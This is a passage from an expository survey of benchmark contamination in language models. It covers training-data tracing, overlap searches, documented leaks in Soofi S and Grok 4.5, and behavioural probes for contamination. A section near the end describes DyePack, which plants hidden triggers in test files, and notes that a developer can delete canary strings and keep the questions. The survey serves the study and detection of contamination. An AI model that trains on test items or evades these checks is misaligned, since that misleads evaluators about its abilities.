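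Lin and colleagues also grouped the results by the language model that each method starts from. Any undisclosed data behind the starting model is the same for every method in a group, so it can't explain a difference between them. Among methods built on Mistral-7B, Causal2Vec averaged 66.10 on MTEB, practically the same as the best rival, bge-en-icl, at 66.08. When they added worked examples to the input, as bge-en-icl does, Causal2Vec reached 66.85.

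The data was still not quite equal. Causal2Vec makes its extra token with a second, smaller model, E5-base-v2, whose developers had already trained it to produce embeddings, using other pairs of texts. Causal2Vec may therefore owe part of its score to data its rivals weren't trained on. Restricting a table to "public data" excludes secret data but doesn't ensure that every model was trained on the same amount.

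*Making Text Embedders Few-Shot Learners* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2024) presents results for two versions of the model bge-en-icl. Li and colleagues trained one version on the same public datasets as an earlier model, E5-Mistral. They trained the other on a larger mixture to compare it with the strongest rivals, because leading models often used more data and some developers did not disclose theirs. They tested both versions on MTEB and on AIR-Bench, a set of search tasks that language models generate automatically, and report no overlap between their training data and AIR-Bench.

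| Test | "Full data" version | "Public data only" version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MTEB, average of 56 datasets | 71.67 | 66.08 |
| MTEB classification | 88.95 | 77.31 |
| MTEB clustering | 57.89 | 46.55 |
| MTEB retrieval | 62.16 | 60.08 |
| AIR-Bench question answering | 54.36 | 55.92 |
| AIR-Bench long documents | 74.83 | 75.98 |

Training on the larger mixture raised the MTEB average by 5.6 points. The technique, which adds worked examples to the query, raised it by only 1.25 points, from 64.83 to 66.08, when the researchers held the training data fixed. A reader who compared the full-data model with a rival trained on the smaller set could therefore credit the technique with more than five times its real effect.

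The larger mixture included a lot of classification and clustering data related to MTEB, and the scores rose most on those tasks. But the smaller mixture did better on AIR-Bench, and Li and colleagues suggest that the full-data version had overfitted to MTEB. In this case, the table limited to public data was also the better guide to performance on unfamiliar search tasks.

Another option is to leave out the affected test rather than the affected models. According to *Granite Embedding Models* (2025), IBM did not train on MS MARCO, a popular set of search queries, because its licence covers only research. Rival models had trained on it, and it is one of the 15 retrieval datasets in the benchmark. On MS MARCO, IBM's larger English model scored 32.5 and BGE Base, a rival of the same design, scored 41.4. BGE Base led by 53.3 to 52.3 across all 15 datasets and by 54.1 to 53.7 without MS MARCO.

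This adjustment is easy but incomplete. Removing MS MARCO from the tests doesn't remove the benefit that training on it may have given the rivals on the other 14 datasets. IBM also trained on three of those 14 (NQ, HotpotQA and FEVER), so the comparison was less free of prior exposure than the researchers suggest. Dropping tests also works only if enough of them remain, and time-series forecasting has few public datasets that no leading model has trained on.

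### The same extra training for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues take the models as they are and give all of them the same further training on the type of task in the test. They compare this with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organizers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

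For multiple-choice tests, the researchers trained each model on three passes through about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks. For mathematics, they used about 600,000 practice problems. This training takes very little computation compared with pretraining, and it cut the newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K to about half a point.

Practice had a similar effect on the multiple-choice versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. The newer models' lead fell from 12.0 points to 1.4 on ARC-Challenge and from 11.4 to 0.9 on HellaSwag. The researchers used the same practice questions as for MMLU, which suggests that practice needs to match the type of task but not the particular test.

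The researchers tested whether the procedure could remove an advantage whose cause they knew. They copied the older models and gave the copies one round of the extra training. The copies gained an average of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' real lead. When the originals and the copies then received the full extra training, the difference between them fell to 0.6 points on each test. This is good evidence that the adjustment works when practice on the task causes a lead.

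The extra training also changed the ranking of whole model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5, whose developers had included instruction data in its pretraining, looked better than Llama 2 and Pythia, and the Pythia models did no better than random guessing. Afterwards, all three families improved with computation at about the same rate, and none looked superior. Crediting Qwen's earlier lead to a better architecture or better general training would have been wrong, at least on these two tests.

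The adjustment requires either the model's weights or a service that allows further training, so an evaluator can't apply it to a product that only answers questions. The researchers also had to leave out models with an unknown number of training tokens, because they could not have compared them at equal computation. The extra training does not erase test answers that a model has memorized. And 600,000 mathematics problems probably teach some mathematics as well as the format of the test, so the adjustment may hide real differences in ability. It shows how good each model becomes after the same extra training, which is useful to someone who plans to adapt a model to a task but much less useful to someone who will use it unchanged.

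### Should researchers have to compare against closed models?

None of these options works well for a commercial model whose data, method and weights are all secret. In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers, 2023) proposed that reviewers stop asking for comparisons with such models. Reviewers could require a model as a baseline only if it is open and "reasonably reproducible". Rogers counts a model as open only if people can download and share it and its developer documents the training data for each version. A model with downloadable weights but secret training data therefore counts as closed.

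Rogers argues that a researcher can't show that a new method improves on GPT-4's. The model's size, its training data and that data's overlap with the test are unknown, and the model may already use the same idea, since nobody outside the company knows how it works. Rogers accepts a closed model's score as an upper bound, showing what some unknown combination of methods and data can achieve, but rejects it as a baseline. Researchers also can't show that they have matched a model at lower cost if they don't know what it cost to train.

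ACL Rolling Review later adopted a milder version of this position. Under its guidelines, reviewers can reasonably ask for a comparison with a closed model only if it bears directly on the paper's claim. The guidelines mention test contamination and the general lack of information about these models, and criticize the assumption that scientific questions are worth asking only of the "best" models. A separate entry tells reviewers not to treat a score below the state of the art as a weakness if the researchers never claimed to reach it. As of March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other research venue with a policy on closed models.

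One objection to comparing only models with equal training data is that leaving out the strongest systems misleads people choosing a model. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarize patient records, and a paper compares five open models and names a winner. If a commercial product makes half as many errors, the hospital needs to know that, regardless of whether the advantage comes from architecture or data. Omitting the product could lead to worse care, even if every number in the table is correct.

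Rogers is right about method claims. A paper that claims a new training technique helps should compare the same model with and without the technique, on the same data. Readers couldn't learn from GPT-4's score whether the technique works. But the reply is right about system claims, because a paper that calls its model the best available for some task is making a claim about every available model, including the closed ones. Under the ACL Rolling Review guidelines, a reviewer could fairly ask that paper for a comparison with closed models, because it bears directly on the claim.

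Rogers goes too far in suggesting that, for now, researchers should neither trust nor produce benchmark results for models whose overlap with the test nobody can check. This would discard useful evidence, such as cases where an open model with clean training data beats a closed one. Michaelov and colleagues go nearly as far when they write that researchers should generally not choose a closed model over an open one based on reported performance alone. That is good advice about reported scores, but a hospital can run both models on its own records and compare the errors.

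Including the strongest systems in a comparison doesn't guarantee that users get good advice. Someone choosing a model for a search engine in 2024 might have picked the full-data version of bge-en-icl because it ranked first on MTEB, even though the version trained on less data did better on the search tasks in AIR-Bench.

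## Tracing a model's training data and measuring overlap with the test

An evaluator who can't retrain a rival model can still try to find out what data it was trained on, usually starting with the developer's documents. If the developer has also released the training text, or built it from public collections, the evaluator can search that text for the test questions.

### Reading the developer's documents

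The main sources on a model's training data are its technical report, its model card (a short description published with the model) and the web pages describing each dataset. For most commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, the search ends quickly because the developer names so few datasets.

Soofi S, a German and English language model that a consortium of German research institutes and companies released in July 2026, is much better documented. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists each dataset by name, with its size and the number of times the model trained on it. It also lists datasets that the team considered and rejected. The model trained on about 27 trillion tokens, and the team estimates that outsiders could rebuild about 99% of the mixture. The exception is Genios, a commercially licensed archive of articles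 from 916 German newspapers and trade publications.

An evaluator with a list of a model's training data looks first for the name of the test. If it isn't there, dates may help. Soofi's team finished training the base model on 13 May 2026, so a test written after that day can't have been in its data. The date training ended is a safer limit than a published knowledge cutoff.

When a developer trains an existing model further, the new model inherits whatever its parent learned, including any test questions. If even one parent's training data is undisclosed, so is the new model's. Lin and colleagues trained Causal2Vec on public examples, for instance, but they started from Mistral-7B, whose developer hasn't published its pretraining data.

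Data written by other models is harder to trace. Soofi's data includes web pages that language models rephrased or turned into questions and answers, German machine translations of English documents, and synthetic competition problems. If the model that wrote such text was trained on a test, it could have reproduced the test's questions in new wording, in a dataset whose name is unrelated to the test. To rule this out, an evaluator would also need to know what that model was trained on.

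Even a complete list of training datasets can't rule out that the data contains a public test's questions, because a web crawl can include them by accident. Checking for them requires searching the text.

### Searching the training text

Developers have mostly searched by comparing sequences of characters or words. Suppose a test contains this question, to which the answer is 54:

"A baker sells 36 rolls in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many rolls does the baker sell that day?"

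Suppose also that the training data contains the same question with "evening" in place of "afternoon".

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from both the test and the training data, then searched the training text for three random stretches of 50 characters from each test item. It counted the item as overlapping if any of the three appeared. This method can miss a short question when one word in the middle has been changed. The baker question would become a string of 92 letters and digits, with 48 characters before "afternoon" and 35 after it. Every stretch of 50 would include part of the changed word, so OpenAI would find no match.

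*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compares tokens instead. Meta's researchers checked whether each run of eight consecutive tokens in a test item, known as an 8-gram, occurred anywhere in the training data. They then calculated the share of the item's tokens that belonged to at least one matching 8-gram. If each word is one token, the baker question has 24 tokens. The matching 8-grams cover the 14 words before "afternoon" and the nine after it, so the share is 23 out of 24, or 96%.

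Meta counted an item as overlapping if this share passed a threshold, which it set separately for each test. A single threshold would have worked badly, because items in a reading test that quotes Wikipedia will have high shares even if the questions never leaked. For each test, Meta chose the threshold that gave the largest statistically significant estimate of how much overlap had raised the model's score. Picking the largest of several estimates probably overstates the effect somewhat.

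Alibaba's Qwen team used matching to clean its training data. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the team found that matching runs of consecutive tokens was unreliable for mathematics and code, where stock expressions are common. It added a rule based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of tokens that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The team deleted a training text if this list had at least 13 tokens and was at least 60% as long as the shorter of the two texts. In the example, the list has 23 tokens, which exceeds both 13 and 14.4 (60% of 24), so the team would have deleted the altered copy.

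Allowing gaps makes it easier to catch small edits but also produces coincidental matches. The baker question contains these 15 words in this order: a, in, the, and, half, as, many, in, the, how, many, does, the, that, day. A long article on any subject could easily contain them in the same order, and the rule on its own would then flag it.

The table shows the three methods applied to the exact question, the altered copy and two other versions. The reworded version reads: "In the morning customers buy 36 rolls at a bakery, and after lunch they buy half that number. What is the total for the day?"

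| Version in the training data | 50-character stretches found (GPT-4) | Tokens in matching 8-grams (Llama 3) | Longest common subsequence (Qwen2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy | All three | 100% | 24 tokens |
| "Evening" for "afternoon" | None | 96% | 23 tokens |
| Reworded | None | 0% | 8 tokens |
| German translation | None | 0% | 1 token |

None of the methods detects the reworded or translated version, although a model trained on either would have trained on the same problem. This is a serious weakness, given the earlier finding that paraphrased test items can inflate scores.

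Matching also reveals little about whether the training data contained the answers. OpenAI's researchers compared only the question part of each item, so they couldn't tell whether a matching page also gave the answer. The answer might also be on another page, in a key that lists "54" next to a question number. All three methods would miss a page with the working ("36 + 18 = 54 rolls") but not the question, even though it would probably help a model more than the question alone. A developer that reports no matches has therefore shown only that its data contained no near-verbatim copies of the questions.

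### Renamed and rescaled copies

Text matching is even less useful when the data consists of numbers. Time-series foundation models train on large collections of measurements over time, such as electricity use, traffic or share prices, to forecast new series. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traces the data behind 22 of these models, published at leading machine learning venues up to January 2026. For each model, it records whether the developers used each dataset for pretraining, for both further training and testing (on different periods of the same series), or only for testing.

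Researchers identified 401 datasets used to train or test 22 time series models. Each team chose its own combination, and only about 24 of the datasets (6%) were absent from every model's training data, so only those could be used to compare all 22 models on unseen series. One team's test set was often another's training data. For example, a dataset of Australian electricity demand was pretraining data for Lag-Llama and Timer, both training and test data for Moirai, and unseen test data for Chronos and TimesFM.

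Using only the few clean datasets has its own risk. Meyer and colleagues cite research in which picking four favourable test sets could make 46% of the models look like the best available. The problem is less severe when an evaluator compares only two models, because only the datasets in those two models' training data must be excluded.

Dataset names were often misleading, so the researchers had to compare the actual values. One dataset in the Monash collection, a public archive of time series, is a subset of the Australian electricity data with every value divided by 1,000. A different set of electricity readings is called "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" or "ECL", depending on the collection. Conversely, two collections contain a 2015 ride-share dataset and cite the same source, but one holds Uber trips and the other Lyft trips.

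The most complicated case is a record of solar power output in Alabama. GIFT-Eval, a popular forecasting benchmark, uses it as a test set, with readings at intervals of ten minutes, an hour, a day and a week. Chronos was pretrained on five-minute and hourly solar data for every US state, obtained from the original provider. TinyTimeMixer and Lag-Llama were pretrained on a copy of the Alabama data from the Monash collection. Converting five-minute readings into daily ones changes nearly every number, so a search for identical values would find almost no matches.

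Later teams handled this differently. The Sundial paper states that the team removed any overlap with GIFT-Eval but doesn't list what they removed. The TiRex and Toto teams noticed the Alabama problem and left the dataset out as a precaution. The TiRex paper adds that it was difficult to verify whether the copies were identical.

Meyer and colleagues cite documented cases in which leakage improved test results by more than 50%. They also found a possible overlap in the published results for TimesFM, whose developers appear to have pretrained on an hourly traffic dataset that they also used for testing. To find out what a team trained on, the researchers had to read papers and appendices closely, and sometimes the source code, even though they were studying published research models, which are much better documented than commercial products.

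### Series from the same period

Information can leak into a forecasting model even when its training data contains no copy of the test series. In early 2020, stock markets around the world crashed together. A model trained on the German DAX index through that year has learned the shape of the crash and can use it to "forecast" the American S&P 500 over the same months.

Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024), who trained two models on daily bus, road and train data from Madrid and tested both on the metro series, which they had kept out of training. The first model's training data stopped where the test period began, and the second's continued to the end of the test period. The first model's forecasts were off by an average of 439 and the second's by 248, about 43% less.

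Nearly all the training series in that experiment closely tracked the metro, so the effect should be unusually large. Meyer and colleagues therefore tried to dilute it. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 484 series, only seven of them stock indices, and tested it on the S&P 500, which they had left out of training. One version of the stock data ended in December 2019, before the crash, and the other ran to December 2020. The seven indices made up about 1,600 of more than 205,000 observations.

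They repeated this with ten random starting points. Up to 1 May 2020, the model with the later data had an average error of about 190, compared with 217 for the other, and it did better in eight of the ten runs. After that date the two were practically equal, at 108.3 and 108.7. The 12% improvement is modest, but it appeared only during the crash, which is strong evidence that it came from leaked information and not from generally better training.

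Meyer and colleagues expect large commercial-scale models to be more susceptible, because they can store more detail and their training data is more likely to include related series. This is plausible but untested, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how large the effect is in real models. Still, the possibility is a good reason to ask a rival for the dates of its training data as well as the names of its datasets, since removing every copy of the test series isn't enough if the model has seen other series from the same months.

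### MTEB's zero-shot score

The maintainers of MTEB, the text-embedding benchmark, turn this kind of tracing into a number. They ask developers to name their training datasets and then calculate what Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, call the zero-shot score:

z = 1 − n_train/n_total

A model's score here is the percentage of the benchmark's datasets that it did not train on. E5-mistral-7b-instruct scores 95% on the English benchmark because its developers trained it on about 5% of the datasets. IBM's Granite model trained on three of the 15 retrieval datasets, so it would score 80% on those 15 alone.

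Training on a dataset here normally means training on its training split, the part its creators set aside for that purpose. These examples come from the same source as the test items and closely resemble them, but they are different items. The zero-shot score therefore measures how familiar a model is with the benchmark's material, and a model with a low score hasn't necessarily seen any test answers.

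Chung and colleagues attribute the top rankings on the older English version of MTEB to training on the benchmark's tasks, and say that some lower-ranked models may do better on unfamiliar material. The results for bge-en-icl fit this pattern.

Chung and colleagues call the score a coarse estimate. It gives every dataset equal weight, whether the model trained on a hundred of its examples or a million. It also ignores data that the benchmark's creators didn't supply. *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how e5-mistral-7b-instruct was trained partly on examples written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which MTEB datasets those two models had seen, and the 95% doesn't reflect any influence they had.

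The calculation depends on what developers disclose. If a company keeps its list of datasets secret, n_train is unknown and the score can't be calculated. An early MTEB filter kept such models on the leaderboard while hiding some whose developers had been honest about their training data.

### Two leaks in July 2026

Soofi's team deliberately trained the model on benchmark questions. In a late phase of training, about 0.05% of the data came from a collection called QA-base, which contained reworded questions from 25 standard benchmarks in English and German. The team meant to use only the benchmarks' training splits. The developers of two other open models, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, had also included material based on benchmarks.

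After Soofi S was released, outsiders examining its published data found reworded GPQA test questions in QA-base, in both English and machine-translated German. Some came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions that evaluators often use on its own. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) explains that GPQA has no training split on Hugging Face, and all its test questions sit under the default label "train". The team's software had selected questions by that label. A full audit then found that questions from three other benchmarks had entered the data the same way, though the team hadn't used those benchmarks to evaluate Soofi.

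During training, Soofi's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or from 64 correct answers to 86. The rise was gradual and resembled the model's progress on other tests, so nobody on the team noticed a problem. The model still got more than half the questions wrong after training on reworded copies of them, which is further evidence that overlap does not always lead to correct answers.

The leak also undermined a claim about the team's training data. Soofi has the same architecture as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, so Droste and colleagues compared the two to isolate the effect of their own data mixture. Soofi scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond, and they attributed its gains in reasoning and science mainly to the reasoning-heavy data late in training. But on MMLU-Pro, another set of hard academic questions, Soofi scored 51.4 and Nemotron 51.6. Much of the gain on GPQA Diamond may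 therefore have come from the leak. The reasoning data may still explain part of it, because Soofi also led by about 15 points on a set of competition mathematics problems.

The consortium responded well by dropping GPQA from the evaluation, recalculating the averages for all 16 models, and reporting that their order hadn't changed. The Decoder reports that the team now automatically checks its training data against all test questions instead of relying on labels. This check should come before any rewording or translation, since text matching mostly fails afterwards. In this case the original questions were the test questions themselves, so even the simplest search would have found them.

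If the consortium had published only the model's weights, this leak would probably have stayed hidden. The training curve showed no sign of it, and outsiders could not have searched the data. Testing the model's behaviour might also have missed the leak, because a model trained on reworded and translated questions is less likely to reproduce the originals. The Decoder's first article, on 13 July, credited the German data recipe with the 9.6-point gain, and readers would have had no reason to doubt it.

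The same uncertainty applies to Soofi's rivals. Qwen3.5 had the highest score on GPQA Diamond in the team's main comparisons, at 50.0%. Its weights are open, but it has no comparable list of datasets. Its score may be legitimate, but Qin and colleagues found that about a third of GPQA had leaked into the base models they tested, and nobody outside Alibaba can check Qwen3.5's data for overlap, which is how Soofi's problem was found.

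The developer itself reported the other leak that month. On 8 July, SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.5, its first model since acquiring the coding startup Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor runs an internal test called CursorBench, which Epoch AI describes as ambiguous coding tasks from real sessions in Cursor's software, such as finding bugs and reviewing code. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier snapshot of its code had accidentally entered the training data and given the model an advantage on this test.

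Cursor left CursorBench out of the announcement's chart, removed the code from the data for future models and began a larger update of the test. It called the effect on the score "unclear". If some tasks involve other companies' code, Cursor could estimate the effect by comparing Grok 4.5's lead over other models on those tasks with its lead on tasks that use Cursor's code. Cursor's product page for Grok 4.5 does list the CursorBench score, and anyone who relies on it needs to know about the footnote.

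Outsiders could hardly have found this leak, because Cursor's code, the test tasks and the training data are all private. Cursor might have missed it too if it had searched only for the wording of the tasks, because the leaked material was code that the tasks were apparently about. An unusually high score on CursorBench would also have had an innocent explanation, since the training data included trillions of tokens recording how developers use Cursor.

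That data would favour Grok 4.5 on CursorBench even without the leaked code, because the test's tasks come from the same kind of session. This is a real advantage for someone who works in Cursor all day, and a fair reason to choose the model. The advantage is much weaker evidence that Grok 4.5 writes better code elsewhere.

Without the footnote, the public would probably have seen a high score with no sign of a problem. Soofi's leak became known because outsiders could read the training data, and Grok 4.5's because the company chose to report it. A developer that publishes neither its data nor its mistakes will appear to have fewer leaks than either, so the lack of a reported leak is very weak evidence that a closed model wasn't trained on the test.

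## Testing a closed model for signs that it has seen the test

Even if a company doesn't disclose what it trained a model on, an evaluator can look for traces of the test in the model's behaviour. Language models learn to predict the next token of a text, so a model usually predicts a text better after training on it, and may even be able to recite it. Some probes need only the text a model writes, so they work on any chatbot. Others need log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token. Anyone can calculate these for a model with downloadable weights, but many commercial products don't reveal them.

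| Probe | Access needed | What a positive result shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completing a test question | Text output | The model memorized the question, though perhaps not the answer |
| N-gram accuracy | Text output | The test's exact wording is familiar to the model |
| Perplexity | Log probabilities | The test's exact wording is familiar to the model |
| Original order | Log probabilities | The training data contained the test's questions in their published order |
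| Canary string | Text output | The training data contained a page with the marker, but not necessarily the questions |
| Membership inference | Usually log probabilities | The text was probably in the training data, with a high risk of error |

### Completing a question from its opening

The most direct check is to give a model the first part of a test question and see whether it writes the rest word for word. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's similarly sized Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems, while Llama answered 2.4%.

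Exact completion doesn't always mean that the model has seen the question, because the end of a sentence is sometimes easy to guess. The researchers therefore ran the same probe on newer problems, including the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench and the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest that took place after Qwen2.5's release. The table shows how often each model completed a problem exactly:

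| Test | Qwen, given 80% | Qwen, given 60% | Llama, given 80% | Llama, given 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 17.8% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

When given 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen completed five of the 30 and Llama three, although neither could have trained on them. An evaluator who relied on the 80% version alone could wrongly accuse a clean model of contamination. With 60%, both models scored zero on the new problems, so Qwen's 54.6% on MATH-500 is very strong evidence that its training data overlapped with that benchmark. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a similar probe with the same pattern, in which Qwen2.5 often completed older mathematics problems and Llama almost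 never did.

This finding cast doubt on a popular line of research on reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt problems and rewards it for correct answers. In 2025, several groups reported that reinforcement learning with very little data greatly improved Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, and one found that even random rewards helped. Wu and colleagues reproduced the gains from random rewards with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the researchers suspected that the training was helping Qwen retrieve answers it had already memorized.

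Researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, which Qwen could not have seen before. They trained the model on 700 problems at a time and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, it improved steadily. With random rewards, it made small and unstable gains on problems with five steps and almost none on problems with ten. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers, its performance collapsed.

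The experiment supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more ways than being new. The researchers found another cause of the apparent gains. They had first tested the base model with a chat template, a fixed conversation layout it hadn't been trained to use, which lowered its starting score. Much of the later improvement only brought the model back to its score without the template.

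A gain by Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a reinforcement-learning technique works. The model's undisclosed training data could affect how much the technique appears to achieve, even though that data is the same before and after reinforcement learning.

### Questions that are unusually predictable

A model may be familiar with a question without being able to finish it from the opening. Perplexity is a more sensitive measure. It is calculated from the probability p that the model gave to each token of a text, given the tokens before it:

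perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2 on that text, and one that gives every token 5% has a perplexity of 20. An unusually low perplexity suggests that the model has seen the text before. For models that return only text, evaluators can use n-gram accuracy instead. They cut a question off at several points, let the model continue, and count how often its next few tokens match the original.

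Low perplexity could also mean that the question is simple, so evaluators need a comparison. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT write three reworded versions of each of the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. They give the example of a model that correctly predicts 38.47% of five-token sequences in the original wording and 21.52% in the reworded versions. This 44% relative drop suggests that the model was trained on the original wording.

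ChatGPT's phrasing may be more or less predictable than the original, whatever the tested model was trained on. Xu and colleagues tried to correct for this by measuring the drop on each benchmark's training and test splits and subtracting one from the other. The effect of ChatGPT's style should be similar on both splits and cancel out. But real overlap with both splits also cancels out, so a model trained on the entire benchmark can look like one that never saw it.

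They applied this to 31 models with downloadable weights and concluded that about half may have trained on the training splits, which is usually legitimate. The stronger evidence concerned individual questions. For instance, Qwen-1.8B correctly predicted every sampled sequence in 25 questions from MATH's test split.

### Preferring the test's original order

Perplexity has no natural threshold, so it's hard to say how low is suspicious. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by testing the order of the questions instead of their wording. If a test's creator shuffles the questions at random before publishing them, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to give the highest probability to the published order than to any other. Seven questions have 5,040 possible orders, so such a model would rate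 the published one most probable about once in 5,040 cases by chance.

The researchers split the test into 50 groups of neighbouring questions. For each group, they compared the model's log probability for the published order with its average over random reorderings, then used a standard statistical test to check whether the published order was consistently more likely. The result is a p-value, the probability that a model with no exposure to the test would favour the published order at least as strongly. An evaluator can therefore set the rate of false accusations in advance, which the other probes so far don't allow.

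To see how much exposure the probe needs, researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, each copied between one and 100 times. For the seven test sets that appeared ten times or more, the p-values were below one in ten billion. For the three that appeared once, they ranged from 0.16 to 0.48, which is no evidence of exposure. The probe became reliable at about four copies. It also misses reworded questions and leaked source material, such as the Wikipedia passages behind SQuAD.

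The false-positive guarantee holds only if the published order was random. The researchers excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 test files because the probe flagged models that couldn't have seen them. One of these models had trained only on biomedical papers, and the other, GPT-2, was older than MMLU. Without this check, about a quarter of the files would have produced false accusations.

They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of overlap. The most suspicious result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on the easier part of ARC, a school science test. With about 30 comparisons, at least one p-value that low would appear by chance about 3% of the time, so the researchers were right to call the result borderline.

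Outsiders could get exact p-values more often if benchmark creators shuffled their questions and said so, as Oren and colleagues recommend. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, relied on a similar shuffling of training data to test whether one model was built from another. Models remember recent training text better than older text, so a copy of a model should find later examples in the original's training order more predictable. The method worked for all but six of more than 40 models adapted from the open Pythia and OLMo families, but it needs the original developer's training order, which closed developers keep secret. The results also suggest that a test seen early in training will leave fainter traces than one seen near the end.

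### Canary strings and planted questions

Test creators can also put a canary string, a unique marker, in a benchmark's files so that developers can filter those files out of their training data. The best known is a long random identifier that BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced in 2022. It is one of more than 10³⁶ possible values, so a model that can recite it has almost certainly trained on a page containing it.

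GPT-4 was one of the first models known to have memorized the BIG-bench canary string, and OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its results for that reason, according to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026). The blog post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have also reproduced it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* says that Gemini 3 Pro reliably outputs the string, and infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

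A model that reproduces the BIG-bench canary string may never have seen a BIG-bench question, because people also put the string in blog posts about evaluation, and other benchmarks have included it in their own markers. Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company removes text containing benchmark questions rather than filtering by canary string. This should catch copies of a test that lack the marker, which a canary filter would miss, but it could let through discussions that reveal a lot about a test without quoting it. A developer could easily use both filters.

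If a model can't recite a benchmark's canary string, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't seen the test. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that the string is useless against a developer who wants to train on the test. Such a developer could delete the string and keep the questions.

*DyePack* proposes a marker that is harder to notice. The test's creators add a few extra items with a hidden trigger to the test file, and a model that trains on them learns to give a particular answer whenever the trigger appears. In a simple version, the creators could plant ten triggers and pick one of four answers at random for each. A model that never trained on the file would give all ten planted answers about once in a million tries. The method needs only the model's text output and has a known rate of false accusations. But it works only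 for tests whose creators planned for it, and it would not detect a model that trained only on the ordinary questions copied from the file.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether an individual text was in a model's training data. It gives each text a score, often based on perplexity, and classifies texts above some threshold as part of the training data. Researchers measure its accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

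Many published results on membership inference have been too optimistic. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) points to research in which high AUCs came from other differences between the training texts and the comparison texts. If all the training texts date from 2022 and all the others from 2025, a method can score well just by telling old text from new.

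*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for these methods, was built to avoid this. It uses OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, and checks that the outside texts are absent from that data. It also matches the two groups of texts on three characteristics. Under these conditions, the best method reached an AUC of only 0.68. Carefully selected mathematics data was the easiest kind to detect, which is slightly encouraging for evaluators, since many benchmarks are mathematics tests.

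An AUC of 0.68 is too low to judge whether a model has seen an individual question. If the scores of seen and unseen questions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen questions will catch only about 16% of the seen ones. On a test of 1,000 questions, 200 of which were in the training data, the method would flag about 33 seen questions and 40 unseen ones, so more than half of the flags would be wrong.

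The number of flags could still be evidence about the test as a whole. An evaluator would expect 50 flags from a model that had seen none of the questions, and 73 is well above what chance would normally produce. But this inference depends on knowing that the false-positive rate is 5% for this particular test and model. If it were 7%, a clean model would get about 70 flags, and 73 would not be unusual. Ertan and colleagues warn that thresholds set on one kind of text often fail on another. Calibrating a threshold requires questions that resemble the test and that the rival has definitely not seen, and with a closed model these usually have to be newly written.

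More powerful methods require training many reference models, some with the text in question and some without, to see what difference it makes. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that this is hard to do at the scale of large language models, and that methods that need less compute are brittle. Nobody outside a leading company could afford to train enough reference models to test a commercial model.

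### Paraphrasing and later training hide the traces

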